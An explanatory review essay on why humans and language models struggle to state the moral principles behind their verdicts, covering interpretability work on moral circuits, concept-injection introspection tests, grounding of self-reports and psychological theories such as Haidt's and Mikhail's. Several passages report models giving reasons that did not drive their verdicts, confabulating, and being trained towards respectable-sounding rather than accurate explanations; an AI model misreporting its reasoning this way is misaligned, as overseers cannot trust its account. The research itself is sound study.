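Suppose a component affects whether a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". It could be responding to the moral content, to any judgment of someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separated these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases. In a moral pair, one phrase might describe comforting a crying child and the other mocking the child. Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and some involved no judgment of conduct. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked the categories.

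The researchers tested 14 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They had already used a separate set of moral phrases to identify ten attention heads in each model that influenced its moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. When the prompt included the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (a ratio of 0.90).

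The heads also mattered for moral scenarios that the researchers hadn't written. On 400 items from ETHICS, removing the ten heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

So these models judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut with largely the same parts. They also hold information about which standard applies. After seeing a few examples, they picked the same standard as the human annotators for 81% to 92% of the phrases. But in seven of eight models, removing or replacing this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%. A model that calls an act "morally wrong, not just unwise" may therefore be citing a distinction that had little influence on its verdict.

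Most of the features that had seemed moral mainly detected words such as "morally" and "ethically", so an active "moral" feature is poor evidence that a model has applied a moral principle. The study can't show how a model weighs the details of a long dilemma, because the phrases were only a few words long and the models completed them without giving reasons.

Other researchers have looked for distinctions within morality. Many use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations for stories about one foundation and subtracted the average for stories about other concerns. The result is a direction in which activations become more typical of that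 foundation. These directions helped separate Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and adding them to the activations shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that such directions are distinct but related in small OLMo models. Their average similarity was 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The directions did not fall into the two groups that the theory predicts, one for protecting individuals and one for binding groups together. But this test could not have given a significant result, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10.

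A moral foundation is closer to a topic than to an operative principle. Denise's and Frank's cases are both about harm, so a direction for care probably wouldn't explain why a model permits one act and forbids the other. If the model cites concern for people's welfare to explain both verdicts, researchers might find that concern in its activations and still not know what led it to judge the cases differently.

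### Has anyone found the intention principle?

No published study seems to have located a representation of harm as a means, as opposed to harm as a side effect, and shown that it drives a model's verdicts. The closest work concerns blame. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read five factors from models' activations: whether an agent acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The probes could read some of these factors, and changing the activations along the corresponding directions changed the models' ratings of responsibility and blame in the way that theories of human judgment predict.

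In that study, however, "intention" means that the agent acted deliberately, whatever result the agent wanted. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch deliberately and freely, know that a man will die, could leave the switch alone, and have the same duties towards him. All five factors would have the same value in both cases, although the intention principle treats the cases differently.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested models for an effect that Knobe found in people, who call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models rated how intentional such side effects were from 0 to 10. The fine-tuned versions rated bad side effects as more intentional than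 good ones, while the original versions showed little difference.

The researchers then ran a fine-tuned model with the activations at one layer replaced by those of the original version. Doing this at a critical layer was enough to remove the bias. The replacement also discards any changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers, so the source of the bias could be in that layer or an earlier one. The result still matters for explanations that cite intention. If such a model condemns an act because "the harm was intended", it may have called the harm intended because the harm was bad.

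Researchers have also steered models towards whole ethical theories, as in *Where Paths Split*, which uses paired directions for utilitarian and deontological reasoning. However, a direction that promotes a theory may not contain that theory. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compared the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under a neutral instruction with their activations under an instruction to follow either Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism. The resulting vectors were interchangeable, so they may carry something that both instructions share, such as a cue to reason explicitly from a theory.

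Researchers could begin a direct search for the intention principle by copying a model's activations from Oscar's case into Ned's and seeing whether the model became more willing to permit Ned's act. They would need to repeat the procedure on stories with no moral question, in which something is either a tool or a by-product, to learn whether they had found a moral principle or a general understanding of plans. They could then check whether the model cites the distinction between a means and a side effect mainly when that distinction affects its verdict.

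### Can models detect changes to their own activations?

A model might be unable to report a principle even if researchers found it in the model's activations. Researchers can test for privileged access by comparing the model's explanations with another model's, but a more direct test is to change the model's activations and ask it to report any change.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several Claude models, all of which have newer successors, could detect a concept injected into their activations. For each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1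 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the models in public use never claimed to detect one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may confabulate further details, such as how the injected thought "feels".

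Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the Swedish study in which people defended opinions they hadn't expressed. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it wrongly accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

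Singh and colleagues argue that evidence of introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce the same report from the input alone. Second, the model must represent something about its own internal state, not merely react to it. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could detect interventions reliably without meeting the second condition.

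Lindsey's injection test provides privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials there. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model, in an odd prompt, that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of interventions on their activations with few false alarms. But both often mistook the odd prompts for such interventions. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and usually reported an internal intervention, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also could not distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. The researchers could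 not test Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations are available only inside Anthropic. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, so it remains an open question whether these or other models can introspect.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Li Ji-An and colleagues that used moral sentences, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The study sorted the sentences by a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict the sorting from examples. The model seemed to have access to its activations, but the sorting closely matched whether each sentence described a moral violation, which the model could tell by reading it. When Singh and colleagues based the sorting on random labels, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common answer.

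Ordinary questions about moral verdicts have the same problem, because a model can identify the right feature of the story by rereading it, without any access to how it reached its verdict.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test in large open models and found that the models could notice an anomaly without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". People who sense a moral difference between two cases and then give a conventional reason for it may likewise have noticed the difference without identifying it.

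*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers some support for Lindsey's side by tracing the detection mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Features in the layers just after an injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. The detection mechanism is more than a general push towards "yes", but a strange prompt might activate the same features, so the finding doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues.

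A model's ability to detect injections also depends on its training. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 42% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In the finished model, removing the internal direction behind refusals raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model may deny noticing anything because training made it reluctant to talk about its internal states. For the same reason, a model's claim that it has no access to how it judged a case deserves no more automatic trust than a confident explanation.

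*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Even a reliable detector of injected concepts might not help much with moral principles. Injected concepts come from outside and put the model in an unusual state, and a detector of unusual states would miss a principle that is part of how the model normally works.

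### Does the report come from the process that made the choice?

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a link between a model's ordinary choices and its reports about them. They call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A report drawn from a stored description of the model's preferences could be accurate without being grounded.

The researchers had trained Qwen3 32B on fictional characters' choices. For this test, they used an early version from that training, whose reports were poor, and a later version, whose reports were accurate. They added a small set of extra parameters to each version and trained these on the choices of one new character. They repeated this for other characters, which produced 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had learned from the same data and made similar choices, but only one gave accurate reports.

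For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added parameters contributed to choosing and, separately, to reporting. They measured how similar the two sets of contributions were, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers could calculate this without looking at the content of any report.

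In both groups, layer 38 of 64 contributed most to reporting the preferences. It also contributed most to choosing in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones layer 49 did. The researchers suspect that the preference information was arriving too late in the network to be put into words. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, which forced it to store the preferences early, its reports became markedly more accurate. If they are right, a model may be unable to state a principle it follows because of where in the network the principle is stored.

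To check the estimates, researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the idea that the same parameters influenced both the choices and the reports.

The measure is still too rough to judge a single model. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate models and 0.10 among the inaccurate ones. If both sets were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate model would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. All the accurate models were also built on the later stage, so longer training may explain part of the difference. A low score may mean that the report is inaccurate, or that the model is what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives a true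 report that doesn't come from the process it describes.

This test would be harder to apply to moral verdicts. A model has to read the same story to judge Frank and to explain the judgment, so the two tasks will share much of their computation even if the explanation is false. Atkinson and colleagues largely avoided this problem by examining only the parameters they had added for one character's preferences. A model's ordinary moral preferences have no separate parameters, but researchers who adapted the condo experiment to morality could avoid the problem by planting moral preferences in added parameters.

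## Theories of why some principles are hard to put into words

A theory of why people cannot state some of their moral principles must also explain why they can state others. In the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues, people gave a sufficient justification in most answers about action and contact, but in only 32% of those about intention. Although they could usually name the contact principle, they rejected it much more often than the action principle. Poor insight into their own minds does not explain either pattern.

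### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that most moral verdicts are intuitions, which appear in consciousness suddenly, without the person being aware of any steps that led to them. If someone asks for a justification, the person looks for arguments on one side only, like a lawyer defending a client. Haidt calls this the social intuitionist model because other people matter more in it than private reflection does. A friend's argument can change a person's verdict by triggering a new intuition, and so can the friend's mere disapproval. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict on their own, or change their minds by imagining someone else's position, but expects both to be rare.

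People take their justifications from what Haidt calls a priori moral theories, which are their culture's norms for praise and blame. A young child may say that an act is wrong "because she'll get punished", yet children of that age also say that hitting and hair-pulling are wrong even if no one punishes them. Haidt concludes that the child is repeating a reason heard from adults, and that research on moral reasoning has largely recorded which reasons each community and age group finds acceptable.

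Haidt's model doesn't specify which features of a case set off an intuition, but it implies that people will find a principle easy to state if their culture has a norm that matches it. The action principle has a matching norm. Cushman and Greene recount that the US Supreme Court relied on the difference between killing and letting die in 1997, when it upheld New York's ban on physician-assisted suicide. But most people also named contact, even though no familiar norm makes killing someone by hand worse than killing them with a lever. They probably noticed the contact by comparing the two stories.

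Many of them then rejected the best argument available for their verdict. Someone who only wanted to defend the verdict, like a lawyer, would have no reason to do that. Cushman and Greene take this as evidence that people adjust their intuitions and principles to fit each other, much as philosophers do. Haidt's model allows for this in private reflection, which he thought was rare. It may be more common than he supposed, at least when people see two cases side by side.

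Much of Haidt's evidence comes from outside morality, and he presents his model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact. In one example, people took electric shocks after swallowing a placebo that they were told would cause the same symptoms as a shock. They tolerated four times as much shock as people who hadn't taken the pill, presumably because they blamed it for their racing hearts. Only a quarter said they had made this connection. Others invented explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a teenager. This shows that people can be wrong about why they did something, but it doesn't show that reasoning seldom produces moral verdicts.

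Evidence about morality itself is harder to interpret. People who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and researchers had assumed that the belief causes the opposition. Haidt replies that the opposition could just as well cause the belief, and the correlation doesn't show which comes first.

### Rules like those of grammar

Rawls's comparison with grammar offers a different explanation. A speaker can't state most rules of grammar because the system that applies them works outside consciousness. Hauser and colleagues propose that all humans have a moral faculty of this kind, which judges actions by their causes and consequences. *The Linguistic Analogy* (Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser, 2010) gives the reasons for the comparison and its results.

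*Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) gives the most explicit version. It treats people as intuitive lawyers who work out, without noticing, what someone did, why, and what else resulted, and then apply legal rules to the result. Two rules cover a very large class of trolley cases: a prohibition on intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent, and the principle of double effect. On this analysis, Frank commits battery as a means of saving the five, while the harm to the man on Denise's track is a side effect, which double effect can permit.

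Mikhail gives two main arguments. The first is that moral judgments have properties that only a set of mental rules could produce. The second, called the poverty of the moral stimulus, is that some of these rules must be innate because children make distinctions nobody seems to have taught them. Mikhail says the evidence gives "at least modest support" to an innate faculty, but does not call any of it conclusive.

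The comparison with grammar fits the intention principle well, since people follow it a little and can rarely state it. It fits the other two principles less well. The law counts harm done with an instrument as battery, so Evan and Frank commit the same offence, and neither of Mikhail's two rules explains why people judge Frank more harshly. People state the action principle easily, so they must either have learned it from their culture or worked it out afterwards. The comparison is consistent with this but doesn't predict it.

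Moral verdicts are also much less uniform than verdicts on grammar. Nearly every English speaker rejects "Him loves her", but people are divided about both Ned and Oscar. Mikhail borrows a distinction from linguistics that could explain this, between competence (what a person tacitly knows) and performance (what they do on a given occasion, when fatigue or inattention can interfere). That is a reasonable defence, but a theory becomes very hard to test if its defenders attribute every verdict that doesn't fit to performance. Critics go further and argue that either people lack the innate rules Mikhail proposes or grammar is the wrong model for morality.

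### Ordinary ideas of cause and intention

People may not need moral rules that distinguish acts from omissions, or means from side effects, if they apply a simple rule against intentionally causing harm. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, use bowling as an example. John rolls a ball towards some pins, and Jane lets a ball roll towards them. Even if both wanted the pins to fall, people may feel that John did more to knock them down and intended it more. If the ball is heading for a child instead, John will look morally worse than Jane, even though nobody has applied a moral rule about omissions.

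To test this, the researchers had to allow for influence in the opposite direction. Knobe had found that disapproval affects judgments of intention, and it affects judgments of causation too. In an earlier study by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people held a driver more responsible for a crash on a slick road if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. People who say that Frank caused a death more than Evan did may therefore say so because they already condemn Frank.

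Cushman and Young therefore wrote a harmless version of each of the 18 pairs from the 2006 study. In one original story, Ed is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car. If he doesn't slow down, the cord will knock a climber off a cliff. In the paired story, Jack could slow down so that a falling climber can grab the cord. In the harmless versions, a rock replaces the climber and the driver is late for the theatre. Twenty people rated the moral stories and twenty others rated the harmless ones. Both groups judged how much the character caused the outcome, how much he intended it and whether he acted permissibly.

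The table shows, in points on a seven-point scale, how much more causation or intention people saw in acts than in omissions, in means than in side effects, and in contact than in no contact.

| Pairs | Cause, moral stories | Cause, harmless stories | Intention, moral stories | Intention, harmless stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1.93 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Intention | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
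| Contact | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

Every difference was significant in the moral stories, but only three were significant in the harmless ones, where people found nothing to condemn. People still saw acts as more causal and more intentional than omissions, and means as more intended than side effects. Contact made no significant difference to judgments of cause or intention. But with 20 people, the study was more likely to miss a real effect as small as 0.15 points than to detect it.

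The action principle may therefore come mainly from judgments of cause, and the intention principle from judgments of intention. Cushman and Greene describe a further sign that the action principle develops before any moral teaching. Infants of six to seven months who saw a hand always reach for a ball expected it to keep doing so. Infants who saw the hand always avoid the ball formed no expectation, although the evidence about its goal was just as good.

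In the second experiment, 500 website visitors judged how wrong various harmful acts were. In one story, a burglar is running from a policeman. In one version, he knocks over a barrel so that it hits a bystander and the policeman has to stop and help. In another, he knocks it over so that the policeman has to dive aside, and the barrel happens to hit the bystander. In other versions, he merely fails to stop the barrel, hurts the bystander by accident, or tries to cause harm and fails.

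Cushman and Young conclude that the distinction between means and side effects depends on intention, and the distinction between acts and omissions depends on causation. When the burglar intended harm and caused it, people rated harm as a means 0.31 points worse than harm as a side effect. The gap was 0.67 points for failed attempts, but for accidents people rated side effects 0.39 points worse. They rated acts 0.17 points worse than omissions when the harm was intended and 0.32 points worse when it was accidental, but in failed attempts they rated omissions 0.29 points worse.

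This experiment is less decisive than it seems, because both theories predict that the differences will vanish. A specifically moral rule against harm intended as a means would also not apply to an accident, and a rule against harm caused by acting would not apply when nobody gets hurt. Neither theory predicts the reversal, which may be chance.

The third experiment relied on the fact that causation affects punishment more than it affects judgments of wrongness. People think that two equally drunk drivers behaved about equally badly, but they would punish the one who killed a child far more than the one who hit a tree. If acts seem worse than omissions because they seem more causal, the gap should be larger when people are deciding on punishment. It was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness, and it was larger for punishment in all six pairs. The gaps for intention and contact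 didn't change significantly. Cushman and Young point out that American law also punishes harmful acts more than harmful omissions, so people may have been following the law.

Cushman and Greene suggest that people have trouble stating a moral rule, even a simple one, because the concepts of cause and intention they reason with differ from the ones behind their intuitions. Suppose a marksman wins a $10,000 prize. The loser can no longer afford to fly home for Thanksgiving, and his aunt chokes to death on a cranberry because he isn't there to save her. By the usual explicit test, the marksman caused her death, since she would have lived if he had missed, but nobody feels that he did. A person who writes down "it is wrong to cause harm intentionally" and applies it with explicit concepts like this one will get verdicts that feel wrong, and will have to add exceptions to the rule.

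The same mismatch may explain what people say about Evan and Dennis. They might sense that Evan intended the man's death more, but Evan and Dennis both knew he would die, so "Evan intended it" sounds false. To state the difference accurately, people need the idea of a necessary means, which few use in daily life. Acts and omissions, by contrast, have familiar names. In an earlier study that Cushman and Young cite, most people who judged harmful acts worse than omissions justified this by saying that the acts did more to cause the harm.

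The effect of physical contact on moral judgments remains unexplained. Cushman and Young suggest that touching a victim may provoke a stronger emotional reaction, and ask whether people disown the contact principle because it rests on neither cause nor intention. That would explain the odd result for contact, since people who noticed its influence would not connect it to anything they think should matter.

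### Is contact just easier to notice?

People may find a principle about physical contact easier to state than one about intention because contact is visible, and this difference may have little to do with how they reach moral verdicts. A silent film of Evan and Frank would show one man pulling a lever and the other pushing someone. A film of Evan and Dennis would show two men pulling levers, and viewers would have to infer that only one of the plans needed the victim's body. Whether someone acts or fails to act is usually visible too.

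This fits the ranking of the three principles better than any theory that treats them all as equally hidden. It also explains how people could name contact even when it hadn't affected their ratings, as some probably did. It doesn't explain why they rejected contact after noticing it, but the explanation from cause and intention does. The two explanations complement each other, because people can name a difference when it is visible enough and then use their explicit views about responsibility to decide whether to stand by it.

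Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to Evan's story saying that the plan needs the man's body to stop the boxcar. If many more people then stated the intention principle while their ratings stayed the same, their earlier failure to state it would be due more to how the story was told than to a limit on introspection.

### Learned categories and shared reasons

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, argue that people may have no rule to report. They compare calling an act wrong with deciding what to pack in a suitcase, which a frequent traveller does quickly from practice, without consulting a definition. People likewise learn to sort acts by encountering ones that others treat as wrong, and they become fast and consistent. Someone who has learned that hitting and kicking are wrong may group the two as harming people. The resulting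 pattern looks like a rule and may be worth stating as one, but the person still judges by sorting cases.

On this account, people can explain a category if they have practised explaining it. They get little practice with taboos such as incest, because people condemn them and then change the subject. McHugh and colleagues mention a Scottish parliamentary committee that dismissed a petition to legalise incest without discussing it. They also see dumbfounding outside morality, as when people struggle to say why they would call an imaginary creature a cat, or are surprised to find they can't explain things they thought they understood.

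The three principles fit this account loosely. People often argue about letting patients die, which gives them practice with the action principle, but they seldom argue about whether a harm was a means or a side effect. Children are constantly told not to push, and the contact principle may be no more than that. However, these predictions are easier to make now that the results are known, and the account rules out little because it allows almost any feature of the context to affect a verdict. A stronger test would measure how often people discuss various topics and then check whether dumbfounding is rarer for the familiar ones. The existing questionnaire results are mixed. In the Indian sample, people admitted having no reason more often for the footbridge case than for incest, even though killing is not a taboo subject.

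A related account attributes dumbfounding to the social nature of moral reasoning rather than to anything in the individual mind. If people normally work out their reasons with others, who supply arguments and objections, a student facing a sceptical interviewer is trying to do alone what usually takes several people. Haidt similarly objects that a stranger who challenges every answer forces people into an unusual kind of reasoning, and that having to find reasons can temporarily change the attitude they are trying to explain.

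This could explain some of the reasons that people abandoned under pressure in the interviews by Royzman and colleagues. It does little to explain the paired cases, because people typed their answers alone for every principle. If the account is right, pairs of friends who discuss Julie and Mark should run out of reasons less often than people on their own, even if neither friend had those reasons beforehand.

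### The rationalist reply

Rationalists hold that moral verdicts come from reasoning, even when people cannot explain them. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, gives the example of an employee who notices something slightly odd in her boss's manner and suddenly concludes that she is about to be fired. She has inferred this from what she saw, though she may be unable to list the clues. May thinks people often judge acts in the same way, by rapidly inferring what the agent intended and brought about. If so, dumbfounding shows only that people sometimes have to reconstruct consciously what they reasoned unconsciously.

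Haidt and May disagree less than their terms suggest. Haidt says that intuition is a kind of cognition and counts something as reasoning only if some of its steps are conscious. May doesn't require conscious steps. Both could accept that someone judged Ned more harshly than Oscar after unconsciously registering the difference between their plans, but Haidt would call this intuition and May would call it inference.

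Rationalists and sentimentalists disagree about whether moral judgment is grounded in feeling. A rationalist has to show that the verdict came from beliefs about the case and that any emotion only followed or helped. May argues that the sentimentalists' best evidence comes from disgust unrelated to the case, and finds it unconvincing. The modest effects in the hypnosis experiments give some support to May's view. But May also counts people as reasoning with a principle if they are merely disposed to judge in line with it, just as someone can reason logically without believing any law of logic. That standard is so weak that almost any regular pattern of verdicts will count as reasoning.

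A stricter test is whether people accept the feature as a reason once they see it. The action principle does well on this test. Contact does badly because many people say that it misled them, so saying they had a reason but couldn't express it does not describe those verdicts well. The intention principle falls in between, since many people never identified it and so could not accept or reject it.

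### What carries over to models

Parts of these theories have no obvious counterpart in a language model. The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus concerns how little children are taught, while a model learns from more text than anyone could read. It is also unclear whether a model has anything like Haidt's flash of revulsion. But Cushman and Young's method would be easy to use with a model. Researchers could ask it how much Ed caused the climber's fall and how much he caused the rock's, and see whether the answers predict its moral verdicts. They would still need the harmless stories, as they did with people, because Raimondi and colleagues found Knobe's effect in fine-tuned models too.

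The best-supported explanation for why models give false reasons for their answers is that they learn to answer and to explain separately, and little in their training makes the two match. Writers usually follow a verdict with reasons that support it, so a model trained on their text learns to do the same. But that text doesn't show which computation produced the model's own verdict, so training on it doesn't correct explanations that misdescribe the computation.

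Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is direct evidence for the explanation, since researchers could compare the account with the model's actual computation. Qwen3 32B learned to follow preferences that researchers had trained into it long before it could report them. When Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to report its preferences correctly for some characters, it also reported its preferences for other characters more accurately, which suggests that its earlier training had not made its reports match its preferences as closely as they could. All three results concern arithmetic or consumer choices, so applying the explanation to moral judgments is still an extrapolation.

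Models may also learn their explanations from human justifications. They would then resemble the people in Haidt's theory, drawing acceptable reasons from their training text. The addition example also supports this theory, because the model described the method that schools teach. The evidence in ethics is indirect. When GPT-4o answered the bake-sale question, it cited the men's tasks and left out their wealth, as a person might. But imitation can't fully explain what models report, because the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could partly report random preferences, which they couldn't have learned from human justifications.

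The third possibility is that preference training teaches models to give reasons that sound acceptable. In this training, people or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. A rater can tell whether a reason sounds fair and thoughtful but can't see whether it influenced the verdict. Kasat and colleagues offer this explanation for "moral ventriloquism", but they didn't compare models before and after such training, so their results don't test it.

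Other findings show only that later training can change what models decide and how readily they report on themselves. For example, it affected Llama 3.1's preference for inaction and Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected concepts. To test the explanation, researchers would have to follow one model through preference training, measure which features affect its verdicts at each stage, and check whether the reasons it gives become more acceptable without becoming more accurate.

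These mechanisms could all operate at once, and they need different remedies. If verdicts and explanations never had to match, training on accurate reports should help, as it did with the planted preferences. But that training might conflict with what the model learns from raters if they reward respectable reasons.

The intention principle is hard for the human theories to explain because people follow it, if only weakly, but can't say what it is. Models, by contrast, are trained on philosophical writing, so they can name double effect as soon as they are given a recognisable trolley story, whether or not it influences their verdicts. A model's naming the principle may therefore show only that the case is famous, whereas the same answer from a person without philosophical training is at least some evidence that they have noticed the difference between the cases.

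The closest human comparison is with the philosophers whose support for double effect depended on which case they had judged first. To test whether a model has the ordinary human difficulty putting principles into words, researchers would need a feature that influences its verdicts but that nobody has written about, so that the model has no ready-made principle to repeat. For example, a model might judge a killing more harshly when the story gives the victim's first name.

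## What asking about principles can and cannot establish

When asked why they judged two cases differently, a person may name a principle that fits the verdicts or one that doesn't. They may also have no answer, deny that the cases differ morally, or name a feature and then disown it. The table lists what each response supports, assuming that the verdicts differed by more than chance.

| Answer | In a person | In a model |
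|---|---|---|
| A principle that fits the verdicts | They can state it. They may have applied it consciously or worked it out when asked. | It can state the principle, perhaps because its training text discusses similar cases. Only new cases can show whether its verdicts follow it. |
| A principle that doesn't fit | This principle alone didn't produce the verdicts, unless they misapplied it. | The same, provided the mismatch recurs when researchers repeat the questions. |
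| No answer | They probably didn't apply a principle consciously. | It didn't produce a principle this time. Training may have made it reluctant to describe itself. |
| Denial of any moral difference | They don't now endorse a principle that separates the cases, though they may have changed their mind. | It doesn't now defend its earlier verdicts. It may be going along with a doubt it detects in the question. |
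| A principle named but disowned | They noticed the feature but don't think it should matter, so they probably didn't use it as a conscious rule. | It can pick out the feature. The objection may come from its training text. |

Cushman and colleagues say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at providing evidence for it. A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that 95% of people who consciously applied a principle can state it afterwards, and that 60% of those who didn't consciously apply it can work it out by comparing the cases. If the probability that a person consciously applied the principle starts at 50%, it rises only to 61% when the person can state the principle (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)). It falls to 11% when the person can't (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40)).

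A correct answer is stronger evidence that a principle shaped someone's judgments when the principle is hard to work out. If only 30% of people who didn't use the principle could work it out, the probability that someone who answers correctly did use it would rise to 76%. A correct answer from a model that has read about double effect may be no evidence that the principle shaped its judgments.

Ruling out conscious use of a principle depends on people remembering whether they used it. Participants in the 2006 study rated all 32 cases before explaining any. If only 60% of those who had consciously applied a principle still remembered it, we could learn nothing from a failure to state it, because people who hadn't consciously applied it would fail just as often. People explained the action principle well after the same delay, which suggests that forgetting wasn't the main problem, although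 that principle may also be easier to work out afterwards. Researchers could reduce this doubt by asking people to explain some of their verdicts immediately after giving them.

### How the question changes the answer

A general question about values can make a model state preferences it doesn't have. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its stated ranking of the values correlated at only about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices. When the researchers let it answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract questions and excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

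The higher figure covers only the comparisons in which the model chose a side, and these may be few, since neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. A model can therefore fail to follow its own stated priorities even when its instructions include them.

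Some models may have no ranking of moral values to report. A model that judges breaking a promise worse than lying, and lying worse than stealing, would be inconsistent if it also judged stealing worse than breaking a promise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for this inconsistency with pairs of short stories, and presents each pair in both orders because the order can affect the model's answer.

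Asking a model or person to choose a reason from a list tests only whether they can recognise a principle, and the list may not include the right one. When Machidon and colleagues asked models to choose their reasons on questions of justice, the smaller open models chose "other" 13.8% of the time.

Researchers also have to decide whether to ask a model for its reasons in the same conversation, where it can fit a reason to the verdict it already gave, or in a new one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested both with four small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed in four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices on 400 problems and used it to infer which attribute mattered most in each of 100 new problems.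 The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the new choices correctly.

When the models named the most important attribute along with their choice, they named the inferred one 61.0% of the time. When they instead rated all four attributes in a fresh conversation, the figure was 61.3%. The fresh conversation made little difference on average, although the type of question also changed.

The 61% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a sensible answer has to name an attribute on which the chosen option is better, and there are usually only one or two. Suppose the attribute levels are random and a model always picks the option that is better on more attributes. If it then names at random one of the attributes that favor its choice, it will name the most important one about 59% of the time. That falls to just under half once we allow for the choices that the statistical model predicts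 wrongly. Some models did much better. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the inferred attribute in 85% of its policy choices, while GPT-5-nano without reasoning did so in 37% of its software choices.

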